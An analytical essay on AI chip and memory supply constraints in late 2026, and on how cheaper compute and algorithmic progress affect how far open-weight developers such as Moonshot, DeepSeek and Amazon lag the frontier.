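| Accelerator | Memory | Chips from one million GB | Peak 8-bit speed per GB, operations a second | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 12,500 | 25 × 10^12 | 12,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 3,470 | 17 × 10^12 | 8,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 3,470 | 61 × 10^12 | 30,700 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 2,310 | 46 × 10^12 | 23,400 |

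At the manufacturers' peak speeds, the same amount of memory supports 24 percent less computing power in MI455Xs than in Rubins. At 40 percent utilisation, the Rubins would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks and the MI455Xs in about nine. Each gigabyte that went to an MI455X instead of a Rubin would therefore slightly reduce the world's total computing power. If the memory were diverted from GB300s instead, the computing power it supports would rise by a factor of 2.7. However, the GB300 uses an older type of HBM, so memory makers would need time to convert their production lines.

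The additional memory in AMD's chip can let a model fit on fewer chips, which reduces the time lost to communication. That could raise utilisation, but AMD's chips would have to reach 52 percent to match Rubin at 40 percent.

AMD could also put less memory on each chip. A chip as fast as the MI455X would match Rubin's computing power per gigabyte if it had 329 gigabytes. AMD has moved toward this with the MI450X, which has less memory than the MI455X.

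But saving memory makes other parts scarcer. Building 3,470 chips instead of 2,310 takes about 1,160 more packages, each with its own logic dies. If TSMC has no spare packaging capacity, the saved memory goes unused. Changing designers can therefore shift the shortage to another part without ending it.

The table also shows that Nvidia increased 8-bit speed per gigabyte 3.5-fold in a new generation of chips, from the GB300 to Rubin, far more than the difference between Rubin and its AMD rival. At 4 bits, the format best suited to inference, the gain is only about 2.3-fold because the GB300 was already unusually fast.

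### Memory, wafers and packaging in late 2026

Forecasts for the end of the memory shortage have moved later. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Epoch AI also expected the shortage to last through 2027 in its May 2026 analysis. By July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until about 2030, according to Roach's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). The company repeated the 2030 date in October.

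SK Hynix gains from forecasts of a long memory shortage, since buyers who fear one sign long contracts. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that customers have asked for more than twice the HBM the company can ship.

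Buyers' behavior is better evidence than sellers' forecasts. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported in August that manufacturers had already finished most of their negotiations over 2027. 鲍 (2026), in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*, reported that buyers were paying deposits and typically getting 60 to 70 percent of what they asked for. Some buyers probably asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut, so the true gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, a chip designer without a contract by December 2026 would find very little HBM left for 2027.

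Advanced logic is no longer easy to get. Rubin and many of its competitors use TSMC's 3 nm process, and Apple needs advanced wafers too. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, which was still too few, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon's chip division had secured more 3 nm capacity, though Nvidia and Apple still dominated. Because 3 nm capacity was short overall, Amazon's gain left less for others.

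TSMC told investors in October that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company says it checks its customers' forecasts against their finances, the progress of their data centres and the power available, and has sent teams to the United States to look. It still finds that demand exceeds what it can make. But its chairman, C.C. Wei, said he can't tell whether the gap will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders as TSMC expands (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*).

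Packaging is tight again too. TSMC expects to reach about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible price rise in October that TSMC has not confirmed. The increase would raise costs for both Nvidia and AMD, according to 许's *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*.

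Doubling the number of packaging wafers won't double the number of accelerators, because the packages are growing. TSMC now produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine prints at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). If every package grew from five to nine times that area, twice as many wafers would yield only 11 percent more packages. Each would hold more computing power, but HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that larger packages with more memory also slow the production machines and take longer to test.

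### How a new designer could add to supply

Some chip designers don't need the same parts from the same plants, contrary to the strict version of the fixed-supply argument. Intel's D-series uses ordinary low-power memory instead of HBM, and Microsoft has chosen Intel's packaging for its next Maia chips. AsiaAI.FYI reports that other customers are turning to the packaging company Amkor and the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC. TSMC has little objection to customers using other packaging suppliers. Asked about Intel's packaging in July, Wei said that TSMC's own capacity was still extremely tight (Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). On the same call, TSMC said that more packaging from competitors would help it sell wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

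These alternatives add the most supply when they avoid the shared plants, which is hard to do with memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, which includes both HBM and the memory chips in laptops. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says that data centres will use roughly 70 percent of all memory output in 2026. A card without HBM avoids the shortage of stacking and packaging capacity, but it still competes for DRAM.

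Designers can also change their chips to suit what suppliers can make. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth it requires for Rubin by 13 percent so that more HBM would qualify. This increases the number of usable stacks without a new plant. Nvidia is already the market leader, so developers didn't need a new competitor to get this benefit.

The most ambitious argument is that competition would shift some of Nvidia's profit to the companies that make the parts, which could use it to expand supply. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, customers paid Nvidia $115.8 billion for products that cost about $29 billion to make. If they had spent the same money with designers earning a 50 percent gross margin, about $58 billion would have gone into making the products. CSIS estimates that a new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion, so the extra $29 billion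 would pay for one or two plants every quarter.

The argument's weakness is that memory makers already have plenty of money. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 80 percent of its revenue, compared with about 67 percent at Nvidia. That one quarter's profit would pay for three or four memory plants, yet the company planned to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in all of 2026. It also plans to return 100 trillion won, about $75 billion, to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on another investment. If rivals took some of Nvidia's margin and used it to bid for HBM in 2027, most of the money would probably become profit for SK Hynix.

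Suppliers are limiting expansion partly because they can't get equipment fast enough. TSMC says the supply of chipmaking machines is tight, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) links to a report that ASML doesn't expect to meet demand through 2028. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and memory makers all need these machines, so a chip designer that switches manufacturers still depends on ASML.

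Memory makers also fear building too much. They have often expanded during a shortage, only for prices to collapse when the new plants opened. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) identifies overcapacity as a risk after this shortage too. Investors evidently share the worry, since SK Hynix's shares in late October were at about half their mid-2026 peak despite record profits.

New buyers can help with the second problem by taking on some of the risk. A customer that pays a deposit and commits for five years gives a memory maker a reason to build a plant it might otherwise postpone. Memory makers have been signing contracts of three to five years, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for whole production lines at SK Hynix, including the ASML machines. CSIS reports that OpenAI secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40 percent of world output.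 Expansion is also safer for suppliers when they have several large buyers instead of depending on Nvidia, which used more than three-quarters of the world's HBM at the end of 2025. If Nvidia lost customers to AMD, a memory maker that supplied both could shift its output to AMD.

Nvidia can sign such contracts too, and has more profit than any rival to pay for them. A new designer would therefore add to total supply only if it brought commitments that Nvidia would not have made. OpenAI's six-gigawatt agreement with AMD may be one, since AMD can take an order of that size to its suppliers years ahead. A start-up with a good chip but no large customer would struggle to make similar commitments. TSMC reportedly now sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for any part of an order above it. It also considers how far the customer's data centres have progressed, according to TechSpot.

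### How long new plants take

Another chip designer would mostly affect which chips get built in 2027, because the number of plants is nearly settled and suppliers have already allocated most of the output. TSMC can still get more output from its existing lines, and designers can change their specifications.

The wait for new capacity depends on how much of the work is already done. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona plant, is installing equipment, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3 nm plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028. These are two of nearly 25 construction projects at TSMC, which plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. In the past, its total capacity usually grew by only about 5 to 9 percent a year, according to 박.

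HardverFokusz.hu says that a new packaging plant takes about three years to reach full output, and customers now wait six to eight months for the machines. Memory plants usually take several years. If a new designer placed an order at the end of 2026, it could therefore lead to a new packaging or memory plant in about 2029 or 2030, unless the designer could take over one already under construction.

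Over that period, competition can make a real difference to supply. Large customers may build their own plants. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing possible use of its capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the factory. If suppliers overbuild, developers would get cheap memory and the suppliers' shareholders would bear the losses.

### How fast total computing power is growing

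Despite these shortages, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant, and they could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

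Supply grew fastest in 2023, when Nvidia dominated the market most. This suggests that the number of designers has mattered less than the number of chips the plants could make and the speed of each new design. It doesn't mean that competition slows growth, since supply in 2023 started from a much smaller base and AI chips had more room to take over existing production lines.

According to 许, TSMC's packaging capacity should grow in 2027 from about 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 or more, a factor of about 1.54. For total computing power to grow 2.5-fold, each wafer would have to yield about 1.62 times as much (2.5 ÷ 1.54). The move from GB300 to Rubin makes that quite plausible, at least if memory keeps up. According to 鲍, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, expects demand for AI chips to grow by 60 to 100 percent in 2027 and demand for memory by 50 to 60 percent.

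### Power, buildings and finance

Finished accelerators also need electricity. AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If computation per watt keeps improving by about a third each year and the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold annually, each year's new chips will need about 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's (2.5 ÷ 1.33). At a site with no power to spare, a new designer adds to supply only if its chips do more computation per watt than the chips already available.

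Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows what is needed to get past these limits. It traces the separate loans for computers and buildings behind about $50 billion of Anthropic's expansion. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The sites range from 168 to 430 megawatts and belong to several developers, so they can all be built at once. The developers contribute land with a large power connection, permits and equipment already on order, which Anthropic can't quickly buy elsewhere.

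The computers in a data center cost more than the building. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far more than the value of the equipment they could seize.

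Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest. Another $4.5 billion without this protection pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. That overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the holders of the $24 billion also get their money back first.

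A large new supplier can add financing even when it can't increase the memory supply. Broadcom and Google both have a reason to do this because they profit from each TPU installed. Google, for example, guarantees data-centre rent. A small chip designer couldn't credibly offer a guarantee that large.

Hutcheson's conclusion in that study, that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, is well supported for Anthropic, because investors committed much of the money when the company's revenue was only about $9 billion a year. The conclusion has weaker support for other companies. An event report by The Information calls capital rather than compute the primary bottleneck, but the speakers came from three neoclouds, which usually pay more to borrow than the largest technology companies. The report cites Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a total bill that could approach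 $7 trillion by 2030. Even the largest companies may soon have to borrow more. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

If money became the limit, price competition would increase supply much more. Going by Anthropic's loans, a gigawatt costs roughly $45 billion, of which about $34.5 billion is for computers. If the computers were 20 percent cheaper, the same loans would pay for about 18 percent more capacity, as long as parts and power were available.

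## Would cheaper compute change who can train frontier models?

When compute gets cheaper, both a university and OpenAI can train models they couldn't afford a year earlier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect raises what a given budget can achieve, including the largest budgets. Since a fall in price causes both, a capability can spread widely without anyone getting closer to the leaders.

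### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown treat training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(money invested in compute))

Here f_h is the price-performance of hardware and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given number of operations. Both improve over time. Training a program to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

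Their main example has three developers: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a second company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the leader reaches a new capability first, followed by the second company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, both companies have moved well beyond it.

For simplicity, the example assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, keep their best methods secret, and in some cases make their own chips, all of which widens their lead. But smaller developers can pay to use the leaders' models, or download open-weight ones and train them further.

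A follower can still catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Software passed 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved it since. The ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice control that recognises 20 commands and wouldn't be more useful if it learned rare words. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot more.

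### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Better training methods and data reduce the cost of a capability much faster than better chips do. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and one of the most systematic estimates comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

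capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used the same methods at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6).

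If price-performance also improves by 49 percent a year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about ninefold each year (6 × 1.49). Matching a training run that costs $160 million, roughly the price of renting H100s for 10^26 FLOP in spring 2026, would cost about $18 million a year later and $2 million after two years. With better price-performance alone, it would cost $107 million after one year and $72 million after two.

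The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families give separate estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

The highest estimates, from 16 to 60 times a year, come from a simpler method. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level. It includes models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Ho and colleagues left those models out to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. Including them makes more sense for estimating how quickly followers catch up, because distillation is one way they do so.

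There are good reasons to think 60 is too high, though. Each line is based on only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that some lines give absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. Few companies publish their training compute, so a line can start from an unusually wasteful model. One line started from xAI's Grok 3, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a drop too large to be explained by a week of new discoveries. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer.

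| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | $54 million | $18 million |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | $31 million | $6 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $18 million | $2 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | $11 million | $700,000 |
| Lowest-compute models, median | 16-fold | $7 million | $280,000 |
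| Lowest-compute models, weighted average | 60-fold | $2 million | $20,000 |

All the rows start from $160 million and assume price-performance improves by 49 percent a year. They cover only the final training run, not the cost of staff, experiments or data.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress either. Epoch AI suspects that most of this progress comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. Some methods also help developers with little compute less than they help the leaders, because the gains grow with compute. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

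### A fixed budget against growing ones

The leading developers' compute has been growing about fourfold a year. A developer with a fixed hardware budget gains only from better price-performance, so its compute relative to theirs shrinks:

share of its original relative compute after n years = (1.49 ÷ 4)^n

That comes to 37 percent after one year and 14 percent after two. Over the same two years, the cost of a given capability falls by almost 99 percent. The developer can train models that nobody could have trained before, but it has fallen much further behind the frontier.

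On the capability scale, fourfold growth in compute adds 0.23 points a year and better methods add 0.30. Their total, 0.53, is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues observed among leading models. A developer with a fixed budget and access to the same methods as the leaders gains 0.36 points a year. After two years it has fallen about a third of a point further behind them, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. Measured in time, it falls almost four months further behind each year.

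A follower that raises its spending as fast as the leaders stays the same distance behind. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, the leaders' progress is equivalent to multiplying their compute by 24 each year. A follower with the same methods therefore has a lag of:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(24)

With a third of the leader's training compute, it is about four months behind. With a tenth, it is about nine months behind.

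These formulas also give a rough value for competition among chip makers. If rivals forced Nvidia's margin down to 50 percent and every developer got 1.43 times as much compute for its money, the $160 million run would cost $112 million. Ordinary progress would deliver the same saving in two months. Because every developer would get the discount, the gap between leaders and followers wouldn't change. If only the followers got it, their lag would shrink by about 41 days. The actual effect could fall between these two cases, because leaders such as Google and Anthropic already avoid part of Nvidia's margin by using other chips.

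The calculation so far assumes that followers get the leaders' methods immediately and for free. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, methods improve through experiments, and in the long run they improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year at a company whose compute grows fourfold, they would improve only about 1.4-fold at one whose compute grows by 49 percent. A follower with a flat budget therefore depends on other people's discoveries, which reach it through published papers, leaks, new employees and distillation.

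### Who holds the compute

The five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its figures for individual companies are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other things.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its published data-centre power |
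| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and Amazon's site in Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under 2 million | Slightly under half of Google's operating total |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million that Meta owned |

Chinese developers had far less compute. Epoch AI's figures for smuggled chips imply that all of China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone.

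A great deal of compute is also used outside the five leaders, for running open-weight models, recommending videos and products, generating images, research in biology and robotics, and training smaller developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have the money to take more of it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI points out that long contracts cover much of the remaining compute, but the leaders can buy out the current users, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1.

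In Epoch AI's scenario, where the two companies' compute quadruples every year and the world's triples, the compute left for everyone else still grows 2.75-fold in the first year. By the fifth year it grows by only 28 percent, a slower rate than the improvement in price-performance. At that point, whatever chips cost, smaller developers' compute would grow more slowly than it had from better chips alone.

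After that, the leaders would have to slow down too. To keep increasing their compute fourfold a year, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' compute would grow at about the same pace as the chip industry, and their lead would stop widening, though it would already be very large.

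Slower compute growth at the leading developers would help followers less than it seems, because it would also leave them fewer new methods to copy. Whitfill and colleagues find that if compute growth halves, so does the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, they estimate that agents will complete half of month-long software tasks in 2033, four years later than if the past trend continued.

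### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The size of the gap in practice is easiest to see with open-weight models, because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score to the day that model's weights became public. The scores come from a combined index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

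| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows every day until the next release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

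DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the classic example of the access effect. Its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and used less training compute. DeepSeek's later V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of the 10^26 example. Renting H100s for that run would cost about $6 million at spring 2026 prices. The cost is low mostly because of better methods, and a 30 percent discount on chips would have saved less than $2 million.

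Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023, has come closer to the frontier than DeepSeek had. It is 64 days behind, which by the lag formula corresponds to more than half of the leader's training compute if both use the same methods. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes Moonshot's computing resources as comparatively limited, so the small gap needs some explanation.

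Part of the answer may be that final training runs use a small share of the leaders' chips. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A run of that size would need only about 12,000 GB300s for 100 days, if their speed advantage over the H100 holds in training. The chips alone would cost about $500 million. Moonshot can't match Anthropic's experiments or capacity to serve customers, but it might well be able to afford a comparable final run.

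The US government has a different explanation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. The United States bars the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and a government memo reaffirmed the ban in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and switched between access methods to avoid detection. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The accusations remain unproven.

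If Moonshot did distil Fable, distillation can explain only part of K3's performance. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 had been public for 38 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July. Fable probably came out too late to shape the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but early enough for Moonshot to use its answers in post-training. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation works only when a better model already exists, so a developer that relies on it will find it hard to take the lead.

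Moonshot also gained from its own post-training. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot reduced its lag at release from 95 days to 64 in about three months without pre-training a new model.

There is little sign that cheap chips played a part in training Kimi K3. The chips Moonshot allegedly used are among the most expensive Nvidia sells, and a company that has to obtain them through other countries is unlikely to get the best price. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, says Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If so, its problem was access, which a lower list price would not have solved.

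Export controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind in quality, but they probably do limit what developers can do with those models. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that releasing the weights was a way around the shortage, since other companies could then run the model on their own computers. But those companies collect revenue that might have paid for Moonshot's next training run. The controls may hurt more from now on, because the newer US restrictions cover remote use of advanced chips as well as sales.

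Moonshot has also needed a lot of capital. It raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, was valued at $50 billion in a later round, and has filed to raise another $3 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) links Moonshot's plan to also list in Shanghai to its need for cash. Very few start-ups could raise $3 billion, even though it is only about 30 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

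### Amazon and other American developers

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team behind it was 11 months old. A new team can evidently get within six months of the frontier in under a year, at least inside one of the world's richest technology companies.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. If Amazon pre-trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Renting H100s for that much compute would cost a little over $20 million. Many companies could afford that, but fewer could pay for the researchers, data and failed attempts that come before such a run.

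Amazon may have saved money by using its own Trainium chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) says that Amazon optimised Ergo to run on those chips, but this is about inference and doesn't show which chips Amazon used for training. Any saving would also go to a company that could already afford to design its own chips.

Smaller American developers are further from the frontier. Training Zyphra's ZAYA1, for instance, took a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier run. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo scored 74.2 percent on the coding test DeepSWE. Among the other American open-weight models, Inkling 2 Small came closest with 67.3 percent, while Beam scored 42.0 percent.

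Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee success either, and cheaper chips wouldn't have given Meta or xAI what they lacked. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 on DeepSWE, and Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro also beat Meta's newer Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's main index. xAI rented a large part of its compute to Anthropic.

### Is a few months behind good enough?

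Open-weight models are good enough for many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, both open-weight models, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. If good enough models stay much cheaper, the leading labs may have to cut their prices, which would leave them less money for compute.

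K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, three fewer than Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. A company that wants help with routine programming has little reason to pay twice as much for a model that scores three points higher.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones and catching up. The length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because developers of open models can copy methods that already work but would have to find new ones as they approached the frontier. Raschka's figures also show no steady narrowing of the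 gap since 2024.

Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Amazon tested several models on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its own businesses. It had kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data.

| Model | DeepSWE, public coding test | Terminal-Bench Science, public test | Amazon's private software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
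| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous generation) | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |

On DeepSWE, both open models beat the best closed ones. On the private tasks, K3.1 Pro was almost 27 points behind Opus 5.5 and only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, a previous-generation model. Amazon (2026) chose the tasks and may have chosen ones that suit Ergo, but it had no obvious reason to make its own model look worse than Anthropic's. These results suggest that open models have caught up on familiar kinds of work but have closed much less of the gap on unfamiliar ones.

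Being a few months behind matters most in winner-take-all competition. In computer security, for example, an attacker with a better model can exploit flaws that the defender's model missed. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the companies with the most compute and to spread as costs fall. In that case, everyone else has until the followers catch up to prepare, which took about nine weeks for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

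The followers' lag also matters for AI research, because a developer whose best model speeds up its own researchers can use that model before anyone outside has access. Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model becomes public, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is longer by however many weeks or months the leaders wait before releasing a model.
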